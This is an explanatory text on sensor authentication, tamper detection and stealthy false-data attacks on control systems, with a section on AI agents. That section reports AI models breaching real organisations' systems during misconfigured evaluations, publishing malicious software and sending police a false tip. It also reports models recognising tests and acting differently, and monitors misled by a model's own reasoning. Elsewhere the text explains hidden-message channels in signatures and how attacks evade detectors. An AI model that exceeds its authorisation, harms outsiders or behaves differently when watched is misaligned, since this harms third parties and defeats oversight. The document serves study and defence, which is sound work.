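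By 2001, the hardware had improved. Makers had moved the battery outside the sealed part, so nobody needed to open it for maintenance. Anderson knew of only one penetration of IBM's 4758 security module, which happened during testing because of a manufacturing defect. He had become more worried about the commands these modules accept. One bank failed to remove a command meant for a single job, and a programmer noticed that it could reveal the managing director's PIN. A gauge would have the same problem if it had a service command that signed any test value from a technician's laptop.

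A sensor is also harder to seal than a bank's box, because part of it has to touch the outside world. If the sealed part contains only the processor, an adversary can cut the connection from the diaphragm and feed in their own voltage, and the processor will sign the result. The enclosure should therefore include the converter and as much of the transducer as possible.

A gauge can monitor its own circuit board for changes where a seal can't reach. Researchers have tried measuring a board's resistance to alternating current, its resonant frequencies and the time signals take to cross it, since an added probe or component may alter them. Others compare photographs or X-rays of the board with those of a trusted one. Harrison and colleagues regard detecting these changes as a statistical problem, because temperature and manufacturing differences also affect the measurements.

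Suppose one such measurement has a standard deviation of 1 per cent when no one has tampered with the gauge, and the gauge raises an alarm at a rise of 3 per cent. A clumsy probe that adds 5 per cent would trigger the alarm at about 98 per cent of checks, while a careful one that adds 1 per cent would trigger it at about 2 per cent. With hourly checks, an untouched gauge would raise about 12 false alarms a year. If each alarm erased the key, the operator would lose a working gauge about once a month. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcards with a detector for abnormally slow clock signals, which gave so many false alarms at start-up that the cards' operating system stopped using it.

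Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how small a disturbance a realistic attack could cause, and none that covered natural variation comprehensively. Most researchers report only whether their method caught a few of their own test cases. Harrison and colleagues recommend using cryptography wherever it can work and tamper detection for the rest. Cryptography between chips forces an adversary to attack the inside of a chip, where the parts are a hundred to a million times smaller than those on a board. This makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

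### When the suspect owns the site

In treaty monitoring, the country suspected of cheating owns the building that houses the sensor, supplies the power and can dismiss the guards. The classic case is a ban on nuclear tests. Underground explosions produce seismic waves, so one country (the monitor) wants to put seismometers inside another (the host). The monitor fears that the host will replace the readings with those from a quiet day, while the host fears that the monitor's sealed equipment will transmit more than seismic readings.

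Encrypting the data would ease the monitor's fear but make the host's worse. Simmons describes a solution called authentication without secrecy, in which the host can read every message but can't forge one. If the sensor and the monitor share a single secret key, the host can get the key only after each message is sent, because anyone who holds it can forge messages. With a public key, the host can check each message before releasing it.

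Simmons then found that the signature itself could hide a message. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the device has a secret number u, and everyone knows the numbers p, w and k, where k is the remainder when wᵘ is divided by p. To sign a reading m, the device picks a random number r and calculates two numbers, x and y:

x = wʳ (mod p)

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

"Mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that wᵐ and kˣxʸ leave the same remainder when divided by p. Someone who knows u can also work out r, which is (m − ux)/y in the same arithmetic. The device can therefore put a secret message in r instead of a random number.

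If p = 11, w = 2 and u = 3, then k = 8. To send the reading 5 with the hidden number 9, the device calculates x = 6 and y = 3. The host checks that 2⁵ and 8⁶ × 6³ both leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, so the signature is valid and the reading looks innocent. The monitor calculates (5 − 18)/3 modulo 10 and gets 9. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one. One remedy is to make the host and the device choose r together.

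A monitor who knows u can also forge readings, and could accuse the host of a test that never happened. Simmons dealt with this in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) by chaining two or more authentication systems, one from each party. Each party has to trust only its own system, and an undetectable forgery requires all the parties to collude. Simmons calls this a complete technical solution, but he assumes that a working data acquisition system exists and that all cheating takes place in the data. That assumption excludes a host who shakes the ground beside the seismometer. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, uses "authentication" to mean both showing that the data are genuine and showing that the equipment accurately reports what is at the site.

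According to Anderson and Kuhn, the engineers who built seismic stations for test-ban monitoring protected the seismometers from physical tampering by putting them in a steel tube, lowering it into a drill hole and filling the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig up the tube would shake the seismometers, which would probably record the attempt. The concrete also fixed the sensors to the rock they were supposed to measure. Unannounced inspections provided a further check.

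Anderson and Kuhn distinguish treaty monitoring from protecting a weapon's firing code. A treaty monitor needs only a reasonable chance of detecting tampering, whereas a firing code must never leak, so protecting it calls for explosives and guards. A host who would lose 20 times as much from being caught as they would gain from cheating should be deterred by any chance of detection above 5 per cent. This deterrence works only if the monitor can distinguish cheating from an accident.

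That is difficult at real stations. Harrer (1989), in *Regional Seismic Test Network (RSTN) Operations Final Report*, describes problems at five unmanned stations in the United States and Canada, with seismometers about 100 m underground. At the Tennessee station, lightning set off three false entry alarms in 1982. In March 1983, another alarm went off. Staff found the outer door locked, but a pin had been pushed out of the hasp and the door switch was broken. Nobody had opened the electronics vault, and there was no other sign of disturbance. An alarm like this could start a dispute between two hostile governments.

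A valid signature would not have revealed two mistakes that technicians made at the same station, because the data came from the right instrument in both cases. In 1985, a survey found that they had left the instruments 30 to 40 feet too high in the hole. Two years later, they installed a seismometer facing 73 degrees instead of 55.6.

The network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses several kinds of evidence to authenticate its data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes authentication as a condition for certifying a station. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes locked vaults with intrusion switches that report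 to the network's data centre. Stations also check signatures on the commands they receive, so an outsider can't order a false recalibration. The data centre doesn't use data that fail the signature check to detect events.

Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from other stations. A host who shook the ground at one station would have to explain why the others recorded nothing, and one who silenced a station during a test would still have to hide the waves that reached stations abroad.

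Stations without such protection are easier targets. GCN (2021) reports that Greek researchers could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors. The test-ban organisation sends its data through encrypted connections, which make the data very hard to alter in transit.

In warhead monitoring, the host may need to remove secret details from the data before handing it over. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device called the Red Box, which combines secret and public keys so that the host can remove these details and the monitor can still be confident that the remaining data is genuine.

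Cankaya is no more optimistic about sealed hardware in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a recent proposal for verifying agreements about AI between rival states. Cankaya considers full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary unlikely in the near future, if ever, so the proposal relies on cameras, sensors or guards around the monitoring devices and uses seals only as an extra layer. The two sides would also agree beforehand on how to investigate a failed check, because a random computer error can look the same as cheating.

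### Cameras and seals in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its inspectors can't watch every store of material all the time, so they leave cameras and seals in buildings that the inspected country controls.

A modern safeguards camera signs its images inside a tamper-indicating housing. This prevents someone from replacing last night's images with older ones, but the camera would still sign an image of a photograph placed in front of its lens. Inspectors reduce this risk by combining cameras with seals, so a cheat has to defeat both.

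The traditional IAEA seal is a small metal cap that holds the ends of a wire together. Before use, the agency records the unique marks on the inside of the cap. After an inspector removes the seal, a laboratory compares its marks with the record to confirm it is the same one. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and logs when anyone opens the loop.

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container in the usual way since the inspector closed it. Inspectors have to measure the material before they seal the container, because the seal can't show what was inside. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they may have to measure the material again, because a new seal can't show what happened before it was attached.

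The tank's operator can do the same with the gauge. A technician measures the level with a dipstick, confirms that the gauge shows the same level, and then seals the gauge's mounting bolts. As long as the seal is intact, the operator has reason to believe that the gauge is still where the technician tested it.

### Signed signals from satellites

A navigation satellite can't share a secret key with every receiver, because anyone who opened one receiver could then forge signals for all the others. The European Union's Galileo system solves this by delaying the key. Each satellite broadcasts its navigation data, including its orbit and clock corrections, with an authentication code, then broadcasts the key for that code about 30 seconds later.

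By then the key is useless for forging, as long as the receiver's own clock is right to within about half a minute, because the receiver rejects codes that arrive after their key has become public. The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine, so Galileo generates its keys in a chain and signs the start of the chain with a private key. Each key in the chain is easy to calculate from the next one but not from the previous one. The service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, became operational in July 2025. Receivers need suitable software to use it.

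The codes prove that the data came from Galileo, but they do not cover the arrival times that a receiver uses to work out its position. An adversary can receive the genuine signals, delay them and broadcast them again with every code intact. A delay of a millionth of a second changes the apparent distance to a satellite by 300 m, and the clock check would not detect it because it allows half a minute.

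The clock error in the earlier power-grid example would therefore pass the check. The unequal delays that change a position would also pass, although the adversary has to separate the satellites' signals first. The adversary can make a satellite seem nearer by delaying its signal by 1 microsecond and all the others by 1.5. The receiver's calculation treats the 1.5 microseconds as an error in its own clock, so the first satellite appears 150 m closer.

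A receiver with a very stable clock may detect a rebroadcast signal, because it always arrives later than the original. A cheap clock drifts enough to hide a small delay. Military systems encrypt the timing signal, which makes it harder to imitate in advance, but an adversary can still receive and rebroadcast it without decrypting it.

### A reply cannot outrun light

Delaying the signal works because the receiver has to estimate its own clock error. A controller that sends a signal and times the reply uses the same clock for both, so it has no such error to estimate. Stefan Brands and David Chaum turned this into a security test, called distance bounding, in 1993.

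The controller sends the gauge a random bit, and the gauge immediately returns a bit that depends on both the question and a secret. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time T, the distance d to whatever answered satisfies

d ≤ cT/2,

where c is the speed of light. The question and the reply have to share the 300 m that light covers in a microsecond, so a device that answers within that time is at most 150 m away. An adversary can delay the reply and make the gauge look further away, but can't make it look nearer.

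A distant device could try to cheat by answering before the question arrives, but it would have to guess each answer and would be right half the time. Its chance of guessing 20 answers in a row correctly is about one in a million.

The gauge has to reply extremely fast. If it takes 10 microseconds to compute its reply, the limit rises to 1.5 km, and the controller can't safely subtract the computing time because an adversary may have faster electronics. A reply through ordinary network software can easily take a millisecond, which would raise the limit to 150 km, so distance bounding needs special circuits. A cable also raises the limit. Signals in a typical cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a gauge at the end of 100 m of cable takes at least a microsecond to answer, which makes the limit 150 m.

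The test is most useful against an adversary who has moved the real gauge to a laboratory across town and forwards its signed readings. It does not help if the adversary has stolen the gauge's signing key and put it in a device beside the controller.

Three controllers placed around the tank can narrow down the gauge's position. To appear at a different point inside the triangle they form, the gauge would have to seem closer to at least one of them than it is. A thief with three copies of the key could still put a device near each controller to answer it.

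Even an exact position doesn't prove that the gauge is measuring the liquid in the tank, since it could be in a bucket beside the tank. The operator can seal the gauge in place and also pump a known amount of liquid into the tank to check whether the reading rises by the right amount.

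## Judge the inputs of a learned model or AI agent

The tank's engineers can check every reading against their equation for the tank, but nobody has such an equation for the websites, files and people that an AI agent deals with. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a program that lets such a model use tools, such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it.

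### A world made of text

An agent may report that a web page looks fake, but its expectations about the page depend on billions of learned numbers, so nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate the way the operator could for the tank's detector. Researchers have to measure that rate by experiment.

The agent's input includes its instructions, any images, the results from its tools and the transcript of its actions so far. Whoever runs the agent can write all of this. Unlike the tank's controller, an agent therefore can't rely on its own record of what it has done. Researchers use this when they cut off a transcript, change a line and let the model continue from the altered version.

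Developers have legitimate reasons to build vats for their agents. Before they release a model, they want to know whether it could break into a computer and whether it would do harm if it had the chance. The safe way to find out is to give it an invented company with invented employees, on computers with no outside connection.

### Two mistakes and their costs

An agent can take a simulation for reality, or reality for a simulation.

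| Surroundings | The agent treats them as real | The agent treats them as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | The test shows how the agent acts when it takes the consequences to be real | The test may show only how the agent acts when it takes nothing to be at stake |
| Real | Ordinary use | Other people suffer the effects of actions meant for a simulation |

Taking a simulation for reality costs little. The agent may abandon a harmless exercise, so the test may underestimate its abilities, but testers usually want it to treat the exercise as real. Taking reality for a simulation can cost far more. Suppose that finishing an exercise is worth 1 unit and attacking a real company does 1,000 units of harm. If p is the probability that the target is real, going ahead is worthwhile only if

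(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000,

which requires p to be below about 0.1 per cent. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation should therefore still stop.

### The misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to find a secret hidden on another computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the environment. Anthropic found the breaches when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar incident at OpenAI. Neither of the two organisations it had managed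 to contact had noticed the breach.

This reverses the tank's problem. The readings from the internet were genuine, and the models' commands reached real systems. The false signal was a statement in the instructions from the people running the test.

In July, Anthropic said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew part of this explanation in September, after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

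Anthropic reports that two of the three models described their targets as simulated for most of the run, and that the third did not. The last column of the table comes from experiments in which researchers edited the transcripts and let the models continue.

| Model | What it wrote about the targets | What reliably stopped the attack in edited transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet |
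| An internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | A statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the tool results from that run, one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of cases, treated it as part of a simulation in 72 per cent, and did not address the question in the rest.

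The comparison is a little unfair to the original run, because the copies had not read the false statement about internet access. But that statement should not have outweighed all the other evidence. Suppose a reader of the instructions starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that the internet is real, and each tool result is twice as likely if the internet is real as if it is simulated. Fourteen independent results would then make a real internet more likely than not. The run contained almost 1,900 actions, so there was plenty of evidence even if many of the results were related.

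What Mythos 5 wrote about reality also had little effect on what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations mentioning that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but about 45 per cent still went ahead. When the researchers stated explicitly that the target was on the public internet, none continued by the original route, though 22 per cent looked for a simulated alternative. At another point, the researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent at most when they asked why it was continuing. In the example above, even 1 per cent would be ten times too high.

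The internal research model did run tests, and it concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. Some of the evidence was ambiguous, such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast. The model classified 31 per cent of its evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy classified 66 per cent that way. The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which in July had looked like a sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

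Opus 4.7 lacked information about permission, so a perfect test of whether the target was real would not have prevented this breach. When researchers asked whether the target was a real company, the model answered yes 89 per cent of the time, but 75 per cent of the time it also answered that it had authorisation. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, but a notice prohibiting access cut the share of continuations that touched the real system from about 69 to 23 per cent.

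The September account adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model usually treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. It had tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

Anthropic found no single cause. It suggests that models may lean towards assuming a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. Mythos 5 also took the date, which was in 2026, as evidence that its environment was staged. A model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so a correct date can look wrong, much as genuine readings look wrong to a controller with an outdated model of the tank.

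An agent's explanation should not count as a second sensor. Anthropic tested a monitoring program on the record of Mythos 5's run. When the program could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When it could read only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

Other tests used live websites from the start. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to perform example tasks on random web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which they flagged as spam. Anthropic has since stopped some of these tests and moved others to offline copies.

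### How often models recognise a test

Testers also face the opposite problem, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from ordinary use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

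They summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. The two sets of transcripts differ, so the figures don't show how much models improved between the studies.

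A score of 0.89 is less useful to an agent than it sounds. Suppose the scores assigned to tests and to real conversations follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of real conversations as tests would then catch about 54 per cent of tests. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, about 1 per cent of the flagged conversations would be tests. An agent that dropped its caution whenever a conversation was flagged would nearly always be doing so with real people.

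These figures describe what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. As an example of unprompted recognition, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of certain runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes related work in which the same model often identified the exact purpose of a test. Anthropic reported that the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

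A model may also carry information about a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this with linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of numbers inside a network. In all six models, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

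### Flaws in the simulation, or the situation itself

If tests and real use produced the same inputs with the same probabilities, no model could score above 0.5, for the same reason that no detector can expose an exact simulation of the tank. A higher score shows that the two sets of transcripts differ, but they can differ in more than one way.

Some differences between simulated and real inputs are flaws that better simulations could remove. For example, Anthropic notes that a language model writes the messages from its simulated people, so they can read like a model's writing.

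Even a perfect simulation would differ from real use in other ways, because testers choose situations that rarely arise in real use. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's runs are tests, and a certain dilemma appears in 10 per cent of tests but in only 1 in 10,000 real runs. An agent that meets the dilemma is in a test about 91 per cent of the time, however realistic the details are. To remove this clue, testers would have to present the dilemma as rarely as it arises in real use, and they would then need an enormous number of runs to learn anything.

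Li and colleagues' scores cannot separate these effects, because their tests include many short exam-style questions while their real transcripts include many coding sessions. They also found a difference unrelated to the surroundings. The models gave real transcripts from a Claude model an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The writing style of the replies explained most of this difference.

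The misconfigured evaluations provide more direct evidence about two models, which both called the real internet simulated. The real internet contains no simulation flaws, so the models were responding at least partly to things that a perfect simulation would share with reality, such as the instructions, the type of task and the date.

This makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation and ran it 150 times with each model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports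 that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about a separate incident, in which newer models may have behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

### The diamond and the camera

A learned model can also replace the equation inside a controller. Suppose a network learns from years of footage to predict what the camera in a diamond's vault will show after any sequence of actions. A planning program then searches for actions that will make the camera show the diamond in its usual place. Some of these plans protect the diamond and others put a picture of it in front of the lens, but the predictor scores both equally well.

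Asking people to label the footage doesn't solve this. A network trained on their labels could learn the rule "the diamond is there" or the rule "a person watching this footage would say the diamond is there". If nobody tampered with the camera during training, both rules fit every example.

Some AI safety researchers hope to look inside the predictor to tell whether the camera shows a diamond because one is there or because someone faked the picture. If these causes leave different traces in the network's calculations, a detector might find them. An analogy from number theory shows how this approach could fail.

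Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime. It takes another number a that shares no factor with n, calculates a^(n−1) and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and the remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime.

But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every permitted a. The powers a², a¹⁰ and a¹⁶ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 and 17 respectively. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 for all three, and therefore for 561. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers. They pass for a different reason from primes, and the test never calculates their factors.

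Carmichael numbers are rare, so a randomly chosen large number that passes the primality test is almost certainly prime. But if someone searches for a number above 3 that passes the test and is divisible by 3, every number they find will be composite. Similarly, if protecting the diamond is difficult and faking the picture is easy, a planner searching for plans that produce good pictures will mostly find ones that fake them.

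Critics of the analogy have argued that a planner would have no reason to choose a kind of tampering that is missing from its predictor's training data, because the predictor couldn't predict that it would work. This holds only for tampering that relies on effects the predictor hasn't learned. A predictor that has learned how light and lenses work could predict the effect of a photograph that wasn't in its training data, just as Fermat's test gives a result for 561 even if nobody has tried the number before.

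A stronger objection is that primality is an unusual case. A network that predicts camera images probably has to represent where objects are and how light from them reaches the lens. A real diamond and a photograph of one would then produce different intermediate results, even if the final image was the same. This seems likely for a photograph, but nobody has proved that it is true for every kind of tampering and every network that predicts well.

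The intermediate results do show that 561 is not prime. The Miller–Rabin test reaches 2⁵⁶⁰ by starting with 2³⁵ and squaring four times, which gives the remainders 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1 on division by 561. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could give a remainder of 1 when squared, yet 67 does too. But mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found fast tests that reliably detect numbers like 561. A way to tell two causes apart may therefore exist without anyone knowing how to find it.

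*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests ways to detect tampering in simpler settings. The researchers built four sets of texts, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. When all the measurements were positive, the detector had to decide whether the outcome had occurred or the measurements had been tampered with. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the sets but did not reach the best possible score. The researchers could check every answer because they had built the examples.

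Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with a tool that turns a network's internal activity into written descriptions. The model's reasoning explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations. Anthropic had no independent record of what the model's internal activity represented, so nobody can say how many of the 44 were false alarms.

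## Limit the damage when the readings cannot be trusted

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can keep the false readings just below it. The operator therefore needs to know how much harm an attack can do without raising an alarm, and what will protect the plant if no alarm sounds.

### Damage below the threshold

A test on single readings raises an alarm when one residual is too large and then forgets it. An accumulating test keeps a running record, so small deviations add up if they persist. The best-known example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

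S[k+1] = max(0, S[k] + |r[k]| − δ).

The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold τ. The operator sets δ slightly above the average size of a genuine residual, so that S keeps falling back towards zero when the readings have not been falsified.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares the two kinds of test against an adversary who knows the model, the test and the threshold. This adversary never triggers an alarm, so detection rates are useless for the comparison. The paper instead measures the largest deviation an undetected attack could cause per unit of time and plots it against the average time between false alarms. A better test allows a smaller deviation for the same number of false alarms.

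They used a room-sized water treatment plant, network traffic from a US water utility with more than 100 controllers, and a simulation of frequency control in a power grid. The utility's traffic produced realistic false alarms but could not be used to test attacks. In the simulation, they could run attacks that would have wrecked real pumps or generators.

One tank in the treatment plant closes its inlet when the level reading reaches 0.8 m, and it overflows when the water reaches 1.1 m. The adversary made the reading rise more slowly than the water. With the test on single readings, undetected attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. With the accumulating test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any spill. That interval comes from an eight-hour run, which would contain only about three false alarms,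 so the true interval could easily be half or twice as long.

The accumulating test also did better in the other two set-ups, except at thresholds so low that the simulated grid had a false alarm every few seconds. A better model also delayed the damage. When the adversary falsified an acidity sensor in the treatment plant, the water took more than five minutes to become dangerously acidic with the best model, compared with less than three with the other two. Given enough time, the adversary succeeded against all three models.

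An adversary who replaces the tank gauge's signal can report the controller's prediction plus slightly less than 3.1 cm at every step, which never triggers the single-reading test. The level then settles about 15 cm below the mark. Against a CUSUM with δ = 1.5 cm, the adversary can sustain a residual of only 1.5 cm in the long run, so the level settles 7.5 cm below the mark.

The threshold τ makes little difference to a long attack. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, show that an adversary who wants to stay hidden for n steps can add a constant amount of

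τ/n + δ

to the residual. As n grows, the first term disappears. A higher threshold therefore gives the operator fewer false alarms and mainly helps adversaries who want to do their damage quickly.

### A gauge that reads 10 cm too high

Suppose that the gauge stays connected and the adversary slowly phases in a false offset of 10 cm. Once everything has settled, the average values satisfy three equations:

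- reading = level + 10
- estimate = 0.712 × reading
- level = 0.9 × level − 0.5 × estimate.

The last equation gives level = −5 × estimate. Substituting the other two gives level = −3.56 × (level + 10), so the true level settles 7.8 cm below the mark. The average reading is 2.2 cm above the mark and the estimate is 1.6 cm above. The controller predicts readings 0.6 cm above the mark, so the mean residual is about 1.6 cm, almost exactly one standard deviation.

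| Test | False alarms | Alarms with the 10 cm offset | Average time to the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual beyond three standard deviations | 0.27% of readings | 2.3% of readings | 44 readings |
| Average of 20 squared residuals | 1% of windows | 55% of windows | 36 readings |
| Average of 20 residuals, keeping their signs | 1% of windows | 97% of windows | 21 readings |

The comparison favors the first test, which raises a false alarm every 370 readings, while the others raise one every 2,000. If its threshold were raised to match their false-alarm rate, the first test would need about 155 readings to detect the offset.

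Squaring the residuals removes their sign, which is useful evidence. Genuine residuals are positive as often as negative, while most residuals under this attack are positive. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares a CUSUM with a test on single readings, both using squared residuals. Squaring makes sense when nobody knows what form an attack will take, but a tank operator can easily average the signed residuals as well.

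As long as the pump obeys the controller, the average error in the level is about five times the mean residual, whatever false readings the adversary sends. An alarm that goes off when the average of 20 residuals exceeds 0.9 cm therefore limits a steady hidden error to a maximum of about 4.5 cm. Averaging 200 residuals lowers that maximum to about 1.4 cm, but a change in the inflow of only 0.18 cm per step, unrelated to any attack, would then also set off the alarm.

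A different controller can make the same offset more harmful. Many controllers have an integral term, which adds up past deviations and keeps correcting until the reading returns to the mark. In Urbina and colleagues' grid simulation, this term cancelled the lasting effect of false commands to the actuators but did not help against false sensor readings. In the tank, an integral term would correct until the average reading was zero, leaving the true level 10 cm below the mark. The mean residual would still be 1.6 cm because it does not depend on the controller's commands.

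### Attacks with no such limit

These limits on the damage hold only if false readings leave a trace in the residual, and a simulated-plant attack can leave none. In the earlier example, adding 2 cm to every command left the tank 20 cm too full. Adding 5 cm would leave it 50 cm too full. The residuals would still be normal, so no choice of threshold or averaging period would reduce the damage.

In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), Porter, Joshi and colleagues tried an attack of this type on a wheeled robot following a path. The false readings came from a simulated robot, with noise chosen to keep the residuals' distribution unchanged. Three standard detectors, two of them with memory, missed the attack. A watermark detector caught it because the simulation did not include the watermark, but the watermark increased the robot's average position error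 from 2.6 to 5.1 cm.

*Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a similar failure in a network of estimators. Two existing detectors flagged an attack at a rate barely above their false alarm rate, because the attack did not change the statistics they checked. The paper's own detector flagged it every time.

Since no detector can expose an exact simulation, the operator also needs protection that works without an alarm.

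### Protection that does not use the gauge

A small device at the pump could reject any command larger than 1.5 cm per step. In normal operation the commands have a standard deviation of about 0.5 cm, so the limit would affect only about one command in 300. The tank loses a tenth of any deviation at each step, so a constant push of 1.5 cm can move the average level by at most 15 cm. This 15 cm bound holds whether the adversary falsifies the readings, the commands or both, as long as they cannot change the device.

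The limit would not work as well if deviations grew by a tenth at each step. The pump could then correct deviations of up to 15 cm, but larger ones would grow faster than the pump could reduce them. Tightening the limit would lower that 15 cm threshold. Such a plant needs strong commands to stay safe, and an adversary can misuse them.

A limit on how quickly commands may change gives the operator more time, but it also slows genuine corrections, and a patient adversary can stay within the limit. Other protections do not depend on commands.

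| Protection | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow pipe | Liquid above a fixed height drains away | Someone blocks it or closes a valve, or the inflow exceeds its capacity; it does nothing about a low level |
| Relief valve | A spring lets it open at a set pressure | Corrosion jams it, maintenance staff set it wrongly, or someone closes a valve in front of it |
| Mechanical limiter | A physical stop or a small pump restricts each movement | Someone removes it or fits a larger pump; repeated small movements can still add up |
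| Separate safety controller | It reads its own sensor and cuts the pump's power | It shares a network or maintenance laptop with the main controller, or staff leave it bypassed after a test |
| Limit on commands | A device at the pump rejects large or sudden commands | An adversary changes its settings or pushes slowly |
| Manual inspection | A person measures the level with a dipstick | The damage happens between visits, or the person copies the number from the screen |

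A protection also has to match the danger. An overflow pipe keeps the tank from bursting, but if the liquid is toxic, the pipe needs to drain into another container. It must also carry at least the pump's full output plus the largest possible inflow. Engineers often size protections for accidents, but an attacker may make two valves fail on the same day, which would almost never happen by chance. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point about fault-detection systems, which engineers designed for equipment failures and accidents.

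That report also describes a software check that predicts whether the plant is about to pass a safety limit. If the prediction starts from false readings, the check will miss the danger. A float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply is cruder but does not have this weakness.

Separate safety controllers can also become targets. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which led investigators to the malware. Stuxnet's designers also had to deal with protection equipment before they could raise the pressure in the centrifuges. Such equipment still makes an attack harder, but operators should test it regularly and keep it off the control system's network.

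### What to do after an alarm

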